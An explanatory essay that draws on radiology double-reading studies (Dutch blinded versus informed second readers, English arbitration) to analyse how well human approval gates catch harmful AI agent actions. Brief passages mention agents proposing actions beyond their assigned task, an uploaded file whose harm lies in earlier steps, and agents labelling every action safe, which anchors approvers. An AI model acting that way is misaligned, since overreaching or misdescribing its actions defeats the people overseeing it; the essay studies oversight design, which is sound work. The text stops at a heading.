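# What second-reader studies in radiology show about human approval of AI agent actions

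## Double reading, approval gates and how two checks combine

In double reading, two people each judge the same medical image. The main example is breast screening, which invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Double reading is standard practice in more than 27 European countries and in Japan and Australia, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023).

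Screening programs use a second reader because trained readers overlook cancers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pool three studies with about 252,000 women. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the readers flag, was 75% for single reading and 83% for double reading, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers clear, barely differed (95% against 96%).

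AI agents have given many more people a job that resembles the second reader's. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using the web. Many agents have approval gates, where they must wait for a person's permission before acting. That person has to notice when something is wrong with the proposed action. Screening programmes have decades of records on how well a second person does this kind of checking, while the evidence on agents is much more recent.

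### One mammogram's path

England's breast screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 about every three years. Staff take two images of each breast and group the images into batches covering 30 to 50 women. A reader typically works through a batch without a break, reading the images of about two women a minute (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*). Readers are radiologists (doctors who specialise in interpreting images), breast clinicians or radiographers with advanced training. "First reader" and "second reader" refer only to the order in which they read.

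The first reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader examines the same images and also decides whether to recall her. If neither wants to, she gets a normal result and her next invitation in three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a group makes the final decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 a group. If both readers want to recall the woman, some centres do so at once and others send the case to arbitration too.

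A recalled woman has more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. In England, about 40 of every 1,000 women screened are recalled, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 32 of them without cancer.

### The choices a programme makes

A programme first has to decide whether the second reader may see the first reader's decision. In blinded reading, the decision is hidden, and the English screening software shows the word "Entered" in its place. In informed reading, which most papers call non-blinded, the decision is visible. Some arrangements fall in between. In the Scottish service studied in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), second readers start blinded but can choose to look, and the records do not show who did. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) reports that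 second readers in Dutch screening in the 2000s could see the first opinion but tried not to look before making up their own minds. Some Dutch papers confusingly call informed reading "independent", a word readers would expect to mean blinded reading.

The other choice is what to do with the two opinions.

- **Recall on any flag:** the programme calls a woman back if either reader wants it.
- **Arbitration of disagreements:** two matching opinions stand, and a third reader or panel settles the rest. In a variant, the two readers discuss the case until they reach consensus.
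- **Arbitration of every recall:** the third reader or panel also reviews women whom both readers flagged, and can overrule them.

The European Commission found no published studies of consensus review for cases that both readers had flagged, so in 2019 the last of these rules was based more on local judgement than on evidence.

The two choices interact. Suppose a second reader who knows that the first reader wants to recall a woman simply goes along with it. This changes nothing if any flag leads to recall, since the woman would come back anyway. It matters a good deal if disagreements go to arbitration, because the apparent agreement means that no third person looks at the case. This is consistent with the different effects blinding has had in different programmes, with higher sensitivity in a Dutch one and fewer recalls in English centres.

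### What follow-up reveals

On the day of the reading, nobody knows who is right. Further tests settle the question within weeks for women who are recalled, but for the others it takes years. Some women who are not recalled will have an interval cancer, a cancer found through a lump or another symptom after a clear screen and before the next one. Sharma and colleagues counted a woman as healthy only if she had another mammogram at least 1,035 days later and no cancer in between.

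According to England's official guidance, *Breast screening*, last updated in November 2024, readers detect about 9 cancers for every 1,000 women screened, and about 3 women later have an interval cancer. To check whether readers missed these cancers, at least two reviewers re-examine the old mammogram, without seeing the images from the diagnosis, and record anything abnormal. In about 80% of cases, the old mammogram showed no visible cancer. In 13%, the signs were so slight that most readers would have passed the mammogram as normal. The remaining 7% were cancers that most readers would have caught, or roughly one for every 5,000 women screened.

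Counting interval cancers therefore overstates reading errors. It can also miss some errors, because an overlooked slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screen. Duijm and colleagues traced eight cancers that radiographers had flagged but radiologists had not acted on, and that were found only at the next round.

### An agent's path to an approval gate

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files and proposes a command, which software checks against fixed rules before it runs. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the order in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*: deny rules block certain actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person allows or refuses the rest. If an action runs, its consequences may appear at once, months later or never.

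The two main kinds of approval gate are permission prompts, which cover a single action such as one command, and plan review, which covers a whole proposed sequence of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its Manual mode stops for permission before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit any files until the user approves it. The user can then check each edit by hand or let the agent continue without routine prompts. If they let it continue, the plan may be the last thing a person looks at before the work is done.

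A permission prompt shows the reviewer the exact command but not the steps that led to it. If the command uploads a file called report.zip, the reviewer can't tell from the command whether the upload is harmless, because that depends on what the agent put into the file ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Plan review has the opposite weakness. The reviewer can see that an upload will follow a database export, but the exact commands may not exist yet, and they may change depending on what the agent finds along the way.

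Gates for single actions are by far the most common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in everyday use as of April 2026 and found that 15 had some form of approval during the task, mostly for single commands or calls. These prompts also tend to show the least information, often one line of raw command text or just a question asking whether to allow the action. More detailed displays, such as a marked-up comparison of a file before and after an edit, usually appear in the rarer kinds of gate.

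A model can also take the person's place, allowing or blocking the agent's actions in an automated permission check. Wang and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Since then, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, has become the default for most interactive sessions, although fixed rules can still block an action or force a prompt. Anthropic gives two reasons for the move away from prompts: people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own tests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). One of the three conditions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a mixed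 design, in which a model could only allow an action or pass it on to the user. The model allowed 8 of 18 actions and passed on the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task.

An agent's proposed action resembles a mammogram that the first reader has passed. The human approver is like a second reader who knows the first reader's decision and sees only the cases that reader passed. The approver's refusal is final for that action, which is equivalent to recalling a patient if either reader flags the mammogram, without arbitration. One difference is that the agent wrote the command it is asking to run, whereas a radiologist plays no part in causing a tumour. Where a separate model checks actions before a person does, that model is a closer match for the first reader.

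The biggest gap is in follow-up. A screening programme can trace a missed cancer back to the mammogram and the two readers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Without such records, a harmful action that someone approved may never be linked to the approval. To measure how often approvers miss harmful actions, researchers generally have to plant them.

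### When both checkers miss the same thing

The chance that an error gets past two checks is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second factor equals the second checker's ordinary miss rate only if the two checkers' errors are independent.

Take 1,000 women with cancer and two readers who each miss 20% of cancers (all numbers invented). The first reader misses 200. If the second reader's errors are unrelated to the first's, the second reader also misses 20% of those 200, so neither reader catches the cancer in 40 women, or 4% of the total.

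Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cancers are hard for everyone, and each reader misses 60% of those but only 10% of the other 800. Each reader still misses 120 + 80 = 200 cancers, or 20%, as before, but the two readers now miss more of the same ones. Both miss 36% of the hard cancers (72) and 1% of the easy ones (8), which makes 80 in all. The share missed by both has doubled to 8%, even though neither reader has got worse or seen the other's opinion.

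If the second reader sees the first opinion and leans towards it, the overlap between their errors grows further. The conditional catch rate measures this overlap. It is the share of the first checker's errors that the second catches, or 1 − P(second misses, given that the first missed).

| Relation between the two readers' errors | First reader's 200 misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Conditional catch rate |
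|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 40 | 4% | 80% |
| Some cancers hard for both | 80 | 8% | 60% |
| Second reader leans towards the first | 140 | 14% | 30% |
| Second reader copies the first | 200 | 20% | 0% |

In every row the second reader misses 20% of all cancers, so you could not distinguish the four situations by testing the second reader alone.

Real data give a rougher figure. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms for two years. The first reader flagged 616 women who had cancer, and the second, blinded reader flagged another 82 whom the first had passed. Radiographers' concerns led to the detection of six more cancers, and 162 appeared as interval cancers. The second reader therefore caught 82 of the 250 women with cancer whom the first reader had passed, a conditional catch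 rate of 33%.

Many of those 162 cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, so the low catch rate understates how well the second reader did. If the English review figures held for these Dutch women, which is a large assumption, about 32 of the interval cancers would have left some visible sign. The second reader would then have caught 82 of 120 catchable misses, or 68%. Counting only the interval cancers that most readers would have spotted raises the figure to about 83%. A conditional catch rate therefore means little unless we know which errors a careful checker could have caught. The same applies to agents, because a prompt may not contain the information the approver would need to refuse.

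Two better-known figures are poor measures of how well a second check works. The share of detected cancers that only the second reader found leaves out the cancers both readers missed. The approval rate for agent actions can be almost the same whether or not the approver reads the prompts. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, an approver who catches all 10 and allows the rest approves 99%, and one who allows everything unread approves 100%.

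### False alarms and what arbitration repairs

Recalling every woman whom either reader flags catches the most cancers that two readers can catch between them, but it also includes both readers' false alarms. Suppose each reader wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 healthy women. If their false alarms are unrelated, the second reader flags 5% of the 950 women whom the first passed, and the total rises from 50 to about 97. If the readers tend to wrongly flag the same women, the total rises by less, but it cannot fall, because the second reader cannot withdraw the first reader's flag.

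The Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues used this rule. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 were cancers and 530 were false alarms. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for the first reader.

Arbitration is meant to remove the surplus recalls. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) follows 805,206 women through English centres that arbitrated disagreements. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitrators turned down about 17,000 recalls, which left 4.08%. The programme therefore recalled fewer women than the first readers alone would have, and it still gained the 627 cancers that only the second reader had found (8.89% of all cancers detected). However, first readers might flag more cases if they knew that nobody would read second.

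The errors a further check can correct depend on which cases it covers. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* says that a second reader who sees only normal screens will probably raise the number of abnormal results, while one who sees only abnormal screens will probably lower it. An arbitrator sees only women whom a reader has already flagged, which is why Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) says that an arbitrator can increase specificity but not sensitivity. Sensitivity can even fall slightly. When the Dutch radiologists in the study by Duijm and colleagues discussed their disagreements, they referred 25 fewer women than if they had recalled everyone flagged by either reader, and one of the 25 later had an interval cancer.

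An approver who reviews proposed actions is like a second reader who sees only the screens that the first reader called normal. The approver can stop harmful actions that would otherwise have run, but every mistaken refusal adds to the false alarms, and nobody corrects it unless there is an appeal step.

### Good judgement and a low threshold

A checker can catch more errors by improving its discrimination, which is its ability to tell good cases from bad. It can also catch more by flagging more cases, which means lowering its decision threshold, the amount of suspicion it needs before it flags a case.

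Imagine a reader who gives ten mammograms a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The four women with cancer score 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the six healthy women score 6, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the reader flags every score of 7 or higher, she catches two cancers and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 5, she catches three cancers and raises one false alarm, and with a threshold of 3, she catches all four cancers and raises two false alarms. Lowering the threshold doesn't make her any better at telling women with cancer from healthy women. A reader with better discrimination might score the cancers 9, 8, 7 and 6 and none of the healthy women above 4, so a threshold of 5 would catch all four cancers with no false alarms.

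In practice, a reader's skill is hard to separate from their threshold for referral. Duijm and colleagues studied eight radiologists whose sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and those who referred more women tended to catch more cancers (a correlation of 0.75). Some of the gap between the best and the worst was therefore probably a difference in threshold, though eight people are too few to say how much. An approver who refuses every request has a conditional catch rate of 100% but is useless, so the rate should be reported with the share of harmless actions that the approver blocked.

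A checker's judgement can also be pulled towards an opinion they have already seen, which is called anchoring. Radiologists call it alliterative error, a term that Cooper and colleagues trace to a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology. A second reader who sees that a colleague passed an image tends to pass it as well. The effect seems to depend on who the colleague is, since de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves.

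Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own examination should have shown it to be wrong. In an experiment that de Vries and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced most.

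## Blinded and informed second readers in the Dutch screening programme

Radiologists in a screening region in the south of the Netherlands switched between blinded and informed second reading every month from July 2009 to July 2011. Because the same radiologists worked both ways, comparing their results can show whether seeing the first decision changes the second. Digital images had only just made blinding practical. When the region still used film, Duijm and colleagues had considered full blinding too complex for everyday screening.

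### Two years of alternating months

*Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) covers 44,491 mammograms from the blinded months and 42,996 from the informed months. In both groups, the programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted it, without arbitration. Researchers then collected two years of medical records to see which of the recalled women had cancer and how many interval cancers had appeared.

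| Outcome | Blinded | Informed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the programme | 83% | 76% | 0.01 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | below 0.001 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 0.51 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if blinding had no effect. For every 1,000 women screened, blinded reading would find 0.9 more cancers at screening and result in 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but it would also lead to 4.4 more recalls.

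The gain in sensitivity is probably not due to chance, but the gain in detection could be. The detection rate depends partly on how many women happen to have cancer in a given month, regardless of the readers. Sensitivity avoids most of this variation because it is calculated only among women with cancer, roughly 400 in the blinded months and 370 in the informed ones.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the conditional catch rate. The programme missed 17% of cancers in blinded months and 24% in informed months. If first readers performed equally well in both, blinded second readers missed about 30% fewer of the cancers that first readers had missed than informed ones did. The rate itself depends on how many cancers first readers found alone, which was 71% in the later series of 99,013 mammograms from the same region. At 71%, the conditional catch rate would be about 42% for blinded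 second readers and 17% for informed ones. Both rates are illustrative, and both count as missed the interval cancers that no reader could have seen.

### What alternation controls for

Comparing the years before and after a switch to blinding would have been simpler, but very misleading in this region. In *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management of axillary lymph node*, Duijm, Strobbe and colleagues (2023) report that between 2005–2007 and 2011–2013, recall rose from 1.4% to 3.3% and detection from 5.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. Digital images replaced film in 2009 and 2010. A before-and-after study could easily have attributed these changes to blinding. Alternating monthly between blinded and informed reading spreads them over both groups, along with seasonal effects and any gradual change in the radiologists' skill.

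Alternating by month is still weaker than assigning each woman at random. Three of the region's four screening units were mobile, so the women screened in one month may have come from different towns than those screened in the next. Two years also contain only about 12 months of each kind of reading. A stricter team of readers in one month would affect thousands of mammograms at once, so a statistical test that treats every woman as a separate observation will overstate the certainty of the result.

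The radiologists also knew whether each month's second readings were blinded or informed. A first reader may flag more freely, or more cautiously, when a colleague will see the decision. Habits from one month may carry over into the next, which would make the two groups look more alike than they would if each arrangement were permanent. The design also cannot distinguish between two explanations for the lower sensitivity of informed reading. The second readers may have looked just as carefully but been swayed by the first opinion, or looked less carefully because a colleague had already decided.

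### How the second reader's influence shows

This region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. If first readers behaved the same way in blinded and informed months, the whole difference in recalls between those months comes from women whom only the second reader flagged. Where a third person arbitrates, as in English centres, the difference also reflects that person's decisions. Blinding was associated with fewer recalls in those centres.

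The records of disagreements show the influence more clearly. They cover 84,927 of the mammograms, 43,184 from blinded months and 41,743 from informed ones.

| Women per 1,000 screened | Blinded | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both readers | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Flagged by only one reader | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Recalled in total | 33.6 | 28.5 |

Disagreement fell by more than half when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Agreement on recalls rose, although the total number of recalls fell.

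A rough calculation can separate the effect of seeing that a colleague flagged a woman from the effect of seeing that a colleague passed her. If each reader in blinded months was equally likely to be the only one to flag a woman, each made 9.6 such flags per 1,000 women, and first readers flagged 24.0 per 1,000 in all. If first readers flagged just as many in informed months, second readers confirmed 84% of those flags, compared with 60% in blinded months. They also flagged only about 4.5 women per 1,000 whom the first reader had passed, down from 9.6. On these assumptions, informed second readers followed their colleagues both when the colleague flagged a woman and when the colleague saw nothing wrong. Only following a colleague who saw nothing wrong could reduce the programme's sensitivity, because a woman whom the first reader flagged came back for tests whatever the second reader decided.

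Second readers disagreed with the first reader less often when they could see the first decision, even when the signs of cancer were not faint. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, by Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, examined the least suspicious category of recall, in which only about 7% of women turned out to have cancer. Disagreements in this category fell from 9.0 to 4.3 per 1,000 when second readers could see the first decision. Disagreements over more suspicious findings fell at least as steeply, from about 10 to 4 per 1,000.

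### The price in false alarms

Dividing 4.4 extra recalls by 0.9 extra cancers gives about five recalls for each additional cancer found at screening. That is a good ratio for this region, where first readers working alone recalled 4.8 women for each cancer in the later series, but it is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the gain in detection runs from 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women to 2.0 more, so the true ratio could be half as high, or blinding might have found no extra cancers at screening.

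Second readers could also flag more women by lowering their decision threshold, without blinding. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) estimated how many cancers a single reader would find at different thresholds. In 2019, they had 21 Dutch radiologists give each mammogram a suspicion score by swiping along a scale on a tablet during normal work, and they used the 40,829 usable scores to make the estimate. Flagging five more women per 1,000 would find only 0.14 more cancers per 1,000, or about one for every 36 extra flags.

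Blinding appears to have led to the detection of far more cancers for a similar number of recalls. This makes sense if the blinded reader notices things that the first reader overlooked, whereas a reader who lowers the threshold recalls less suspicious findings from among those already noticed. But this is a loose comparison of one reader in 2019 with a pair of readers ten years earlier, and the interval for blinding includes 0.14.

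Weber and colleagues found that core needle biopsies, in which a doctor removes a small cylinder of tissue through a hollow needle, were more common in blinded months than in informed months. Biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 6.0 per 1,000 women screened in informed months to 7.5 in blinded months, and biopsies guided by X-ray rose from 6.6 to 8.1. That is about three more biopsies per 1,000 women in total, of which about 2.4 were in women whose tests found no cancer. The share of biopsies that found cancer did not differ significantly.

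A false alarm may also put women off screening. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, followed 12,878 women from the same region after a false alarm. Within three years, 84% of those who had needed only more imaging returned to the programme, compared with 76% after a needle biopsy and 70% after a surgical one. Many of the others had mammograms in hospital instead. Including those, about 91% of all the women had another mammogram, and the type of biopsy made no significant difference. The extra biopsies therefore seem to have shifted women from the programme to hospital mammograms more than they stopped them from having mammograms.

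### A larger series, and a doubt about its blinding

Coolen and colleagues measured the second reader's overall contribution in the later series. Between July 2013 and January 2015, the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%, which works out at 7.5 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

Of the women recalled only because of the second reader, 69% needed only imaging, compared with 59% of those the first reader flagged. The additional cancers were somewhat less aggressive. Among the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some cancers of this kind would never have caused harm, so finding 82 more may have helped fewer than 82 women. The fall in interval cancers under blinded reading is more reassuring, because those cancers had already begun to cause symptoms.

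The paper describes all these readings as blinded, but there is reason to doubt this. Duijm and colleagues and Voogd and colleagues, two groups that share members with the original paper's team, write that the region switched from informed to blinded reading in 2015, when the series had already ended or was about to end.

The rate of disagreement also looks too low for blinded reading. Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues report in *Characteristics of screen-detected cancers following concordant or discordant recalls* that the readers disagreed on 28% of the recalls in the same series. In the earlier study, readers disagreed on 57% of recalls in blinded months and 29% in informed months.

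Combined, the two papers show that the first reader alone flagged 385 women, 18 of whom had cancer, while the second reader alone flagged 612, of whom 82 had cancer. If neither reader can see the other's decision and the same radiologists take both roles, the two readers' numbers should be about equal. This kind of imbalance would arise if second readers could see the first decision and usually went along with a flag, or if the rota put the better readers second.

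However, the paper's explicit account of its own method suggests that the second readers were blinded. The programme's sensitivity in this series, 81%, was also closer to that of the blinded months in the earlier study than to that of the informed ones. Whether all the second readers were blinded remains open, and the answer affects how to interpret their conditional catch rate of 33%. If some of them could see the first decision, fully blinded readers might have caught more.

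From 2015, a third radiologist became involved when the two readers disagreed, according to Gommers, Voogd and colleagues (2021), in *Breast magnetic resonance imaging as a problem solving tool in women recalled*. Dutch projections suggest that such arbitration reduces recalls but can lose some of the sensitivity gained by blinding. De Vries and colleagues noted in 2023 that European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

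### An approver who sees the agent's verdict first

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder and adds that this is a safe clean-up of temporary files. The approver reads that verdict before looking at the folder, much as an informed second reader knows that a colleague has judged a mammogram normal. The Dutch result suggests that this approver would stop fewer harmful actions than one who judged the command before seeing the verdict, but would also refuse fewer harmless ones.

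The size of the effect may be quite different when people approve an agent's actions. A first reader's opinion varies from case to case and is usually right, so a second reader has some reason to give it weight. If an agent describes every action as safe, the description doesn't help the approver judge whether a particular action is safe. Some approvers may learn to ignore the description, while others may stop checking the actions.

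An approval gate cannot be blinded completely, because the request itself reveals that the agent has selected the action. A second radiologist can read the whole mammogram without the first reader's opinion, but an approver may need the agent to explain what a command is for. A designer could still show the approver the command, the affected files and the steps that led to the request, and withhold the agent's own assessment of the risk until the approver has made a provisional decision.

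Dutch screening now uses a similar order for warnings from radiographers, who take the images and can mark a mammogram as suspicious. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* reports a study of about 110,000 women from 2017 to 2019. Radiologists who saw the warnings while reading recalled 2.4% of women, against 2.1% for those who did not, and found no more cancers (6.4 against 6.5 per 1,000). Seeing the warnings raised recalls, whereas in informed double reading, seeing the opinion of a first reader who had passed nearly every mammogram lowered them.

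The programme has since changed its procedure, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation*. Radiologists now read the images first, then see any warning and can change their decision. Geertse, one of the researchers, said further research was needed to show whether this order gives better results. Van der Waal and colleagues describe a comparable option for cases where the two radiologists disagree, in which the second reader looks at the mammogram again, this time knowing the first reader's decision.

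## Blinded second readers in England, where disagreements are arbitrated

English screening centres send disagreements between readers to arbitration, whereas the Dutch region recalled every woman either reader flagged. Cooper and colleagues studied blinding under the English rule, using records from a trial of reading order. The records cover 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The second reader was blinded for 34.2% of them.

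The Dutch radiologists alternated by month, but most English centres kept to one arrangement. Fourteen used blinded reading, 23 used informed reading and six used both. The researchers classified each case as blinded or informed from the screening software, where the first reader chooses whether to hide their decision and the second reader can change that setting. "Informed" therefore means only that second readers could see the first decision, as the software did not record whether they looked. Blinded readers could have found the decision in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think they rarely had time.

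### Second readers followed recalls but not passes

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, an informed second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. When the first reader had passed her, the second reader flagged her 2.32% of the time if informed and 2.33% if blinded. These estimates are adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and between centres. The unadjusted figures for all women show the same pattern.

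| Women per 1,000 screened | Blinded | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both readers | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Flagged by the first reader only | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Flagged by the second reader only | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Recalled, but had no cancer | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Cancers detected | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The first three rows are calculated from the published totals and rates of disagreement. By this calculation, informed second readers confirmed 67% of the first readers' flags, and blinded ones confirmed 61%. The difference is probably not due to a greater willingness to recall women in general, because informed readers would then also have flagged more of the women whom first readers had passed.

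When second readers could see the first reader's decision, disagreements fell by about 6% in England, compared with more than half in the Netherlands.

Smith, who introduced the term "alliterative error", expected radiologists to repeat a colleague's overreaction to a harmless finding as well as an oversight. The English records show only the pull towards recall.

### How a copied recall skips arbitration

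Arbitrators reject most recalls that only one reader wants. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed decisions for 401,682 women from the same trial, all with blinded second readers. If every recall that both readers wanted stood, arbitrators recalled about 23% of the women on whom the readers disagreed.

Suppose first readers want to recall 1,000 women at their first screen.

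1. Blinded second readers agree about 698 of them, and the other 302 go to arbitration. Arbitrators recall 23% of those, or 69, which makes 767 recalls in all.
2. Informed second readers agree about 747, and only 253 go to arbitration. Arbitrators recall 58 of those, which makes 805.
3. The informed readers have therefore agreed to 49 recalls that blinded readers would have disputed. Arbitrators would have recalled 11 of these women and spared the other 38.

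Nearly all of these extra recalls would be false alarms. In the data from Quinn and colleagues, only about 3% of the women whom the first reader flagged and the second passed had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. The example assumes that the 49 copied recalls are typical of disputed cases. If second readers mainly copy their colleagues on the more suspicious mammograms, arbitrators would have recalled more of the 49 anyway, and copying would add fewer recalls.

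In the Dutch region, where one reader's flag was enough for a recall, blinding raised recalls because blinded second readers flagged roughly twice as many of the women whom first readers had passed. In England, second readers flagged 16 such women per 1,000 whether or not they were blinded. Blinding there probably lowered recalls by sending more first-reader flags to arbitration.

A Dutch reanalysis that Cooper and colleagues describe supports this explanation. Long after the real decisions, a third radiologist reviewed the disputed mammograms from the alternating months and decided which women to recall. Without arbitration, blinded reading had led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women than informed reading. With the third radiologist's decisions, it would have led to slightly fewer (2.2% of women, compared with 2.3% for informed reading). The women and the first two readers' decisions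 were the same in both calculations, so arbitration alone accounts for the change. Nobody tested whether the remaining difference of 0.1 percentage points could be due to chance.

Arbitration can also dismiss real cancers. In the study by Quinn and colleagues, at least one reader flagged about 3,930 women who were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round, but only 3,539 of them were diagnosed at the original screen. The other 390 or so include women whom arbitrators decided not to recall, women whose further tests found nothing, and women whose cancer was unrelated to the original flag.

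### Fewer recalls, but not necessarily because of blinding

Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was informed. They detected cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% of women respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without it. Blinding was associated with about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women and no drop in cancer detection.

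Cooper and colleagues warn that differences between the centres may explain part of this. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). They may have decided differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision, or regular blinded reading may have trained them to judge better. The centres that used blinding may also have had more experienced readers or served different populations.

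Much of the drop in recalls could be due to the first readers, who flagged 2.6 fewer women per 1,000. About 70% of first-reader flags ended in recall. If the missing flags had led to recall at that rate, they would account for 1.8 of the 2.0 fewer recalls per 1,000. But they were probably flags on less suspicious mammograms, which arbitrators turn down more often, so the real contribution is likely to be smaller.

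The six centres that used both arrangements allow a better comparison, because many differences between centres cancel out. Among the 179,573 women at these centres, the odds of recall were about 12% lower with blinding (margin of error 7% to 17%). But readers could change the setting themselves, so those who chose blinding may have differed from those who did not.

The effect in the main model is also larger than copying alone could produce. For a woman of average age who had been screened before, blinding lowered the odds of recall by 13%. Quinn and colleagues found that blinded first readers flagged about 39 of every 1,000 such women, and that 30 were recalled. With informed reading, a 13% difference in odds would mean about four more recalls per 1,000. If informed second readers confirmed an extra five or six of every 100 flags, they would add only about two recalls per 1,000, even if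 arbitrators would otherwise have rejected all of them. At least half of the modelled effect must therefore have some other cause.

Cooper and colleagues nevertheless recommend blinding wherever disagreements go to arbitration. This seems reasonable, since blinding takes little effort and they found no sign of harm, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Could the English figures hide missed cancers?

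Second readers flagged almost exactly the same share of the women the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. They could still have caught different numbers of cancers, because very few of the women they flagged had cancer.

In the study by Quinn and colleagues, first readers passed 381,119 women, of whom 3,343 had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. Many of those cancers were probably invisible on the first mammogram or had not yet developed. The blinded second readers flagged 6,366 of the passed women, and 418 of those had cancer. If seeing the first decision had made the second readers overlook a quarter of those 418 cancers, the share of passed women they flagged would have fallen only from 1.67% to 1.64%. The model used by Cooper and colleagues could not have detected such a small change.

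Counting cancers directly is more informative. In Cooper and colleagues' published totals, second readers found 289 cancers that the first reader had missed when they were blinded (0.76 per 1,000 women) and 584 when they were not (0.79 per 1,000). The paper's counts of interval cancers over three years also allow a rough estimate of the conditional catch rate. If the first reader had passed all the women who were not recalled and later had an interval cancer, second readers caught 29% of the first readers' misses when blinded and 30% when informed. Chance could plausibly have hidden a benefit from blinding of about two percentage points, but not one of ten.

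The Dutch results look very different.

| | England, blinded | England, informed | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the programme | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83% | 76% |
| Conditional catch rate (rough estimate) | 29% | 30% | 42% | 17% |

The rarity of missed cancers does not explain this contrast. The English figures include almost 11,900 women with cancer, compared with about 770 in the Dutch study, so an effect as large as the Dutch one should have been obvious. Differences in first readers' skill do not seem to have hidden such an effect either, since first readers caught about 74% of cancers in both English groups. Centres may have differed in how completely they recorded interval cancers, but that would not affect the number of cancers that only the second reader found.

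Another possible explanation is that English second readers rarely looked at the first decision, even when they could. They may also have been more confident than their Dutch counterparts. Of the cancers detected at these English centres, 873 were flagged only by the second reader and 313 only by the first. The imbalance also appears when second readers were blinded, so copying cannot fully explain it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that senior staff more often read second. The Dutch study had the better design, because the same radiologists read both with and without blinding, but it was small enough that chance could have exaggerated the effect. Together, the studies suggest that seeing a colleague's "normal" can lead a second reader to catch fewer cancers, but doesn't always.

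### Why a recall may be more persuasive than a pass

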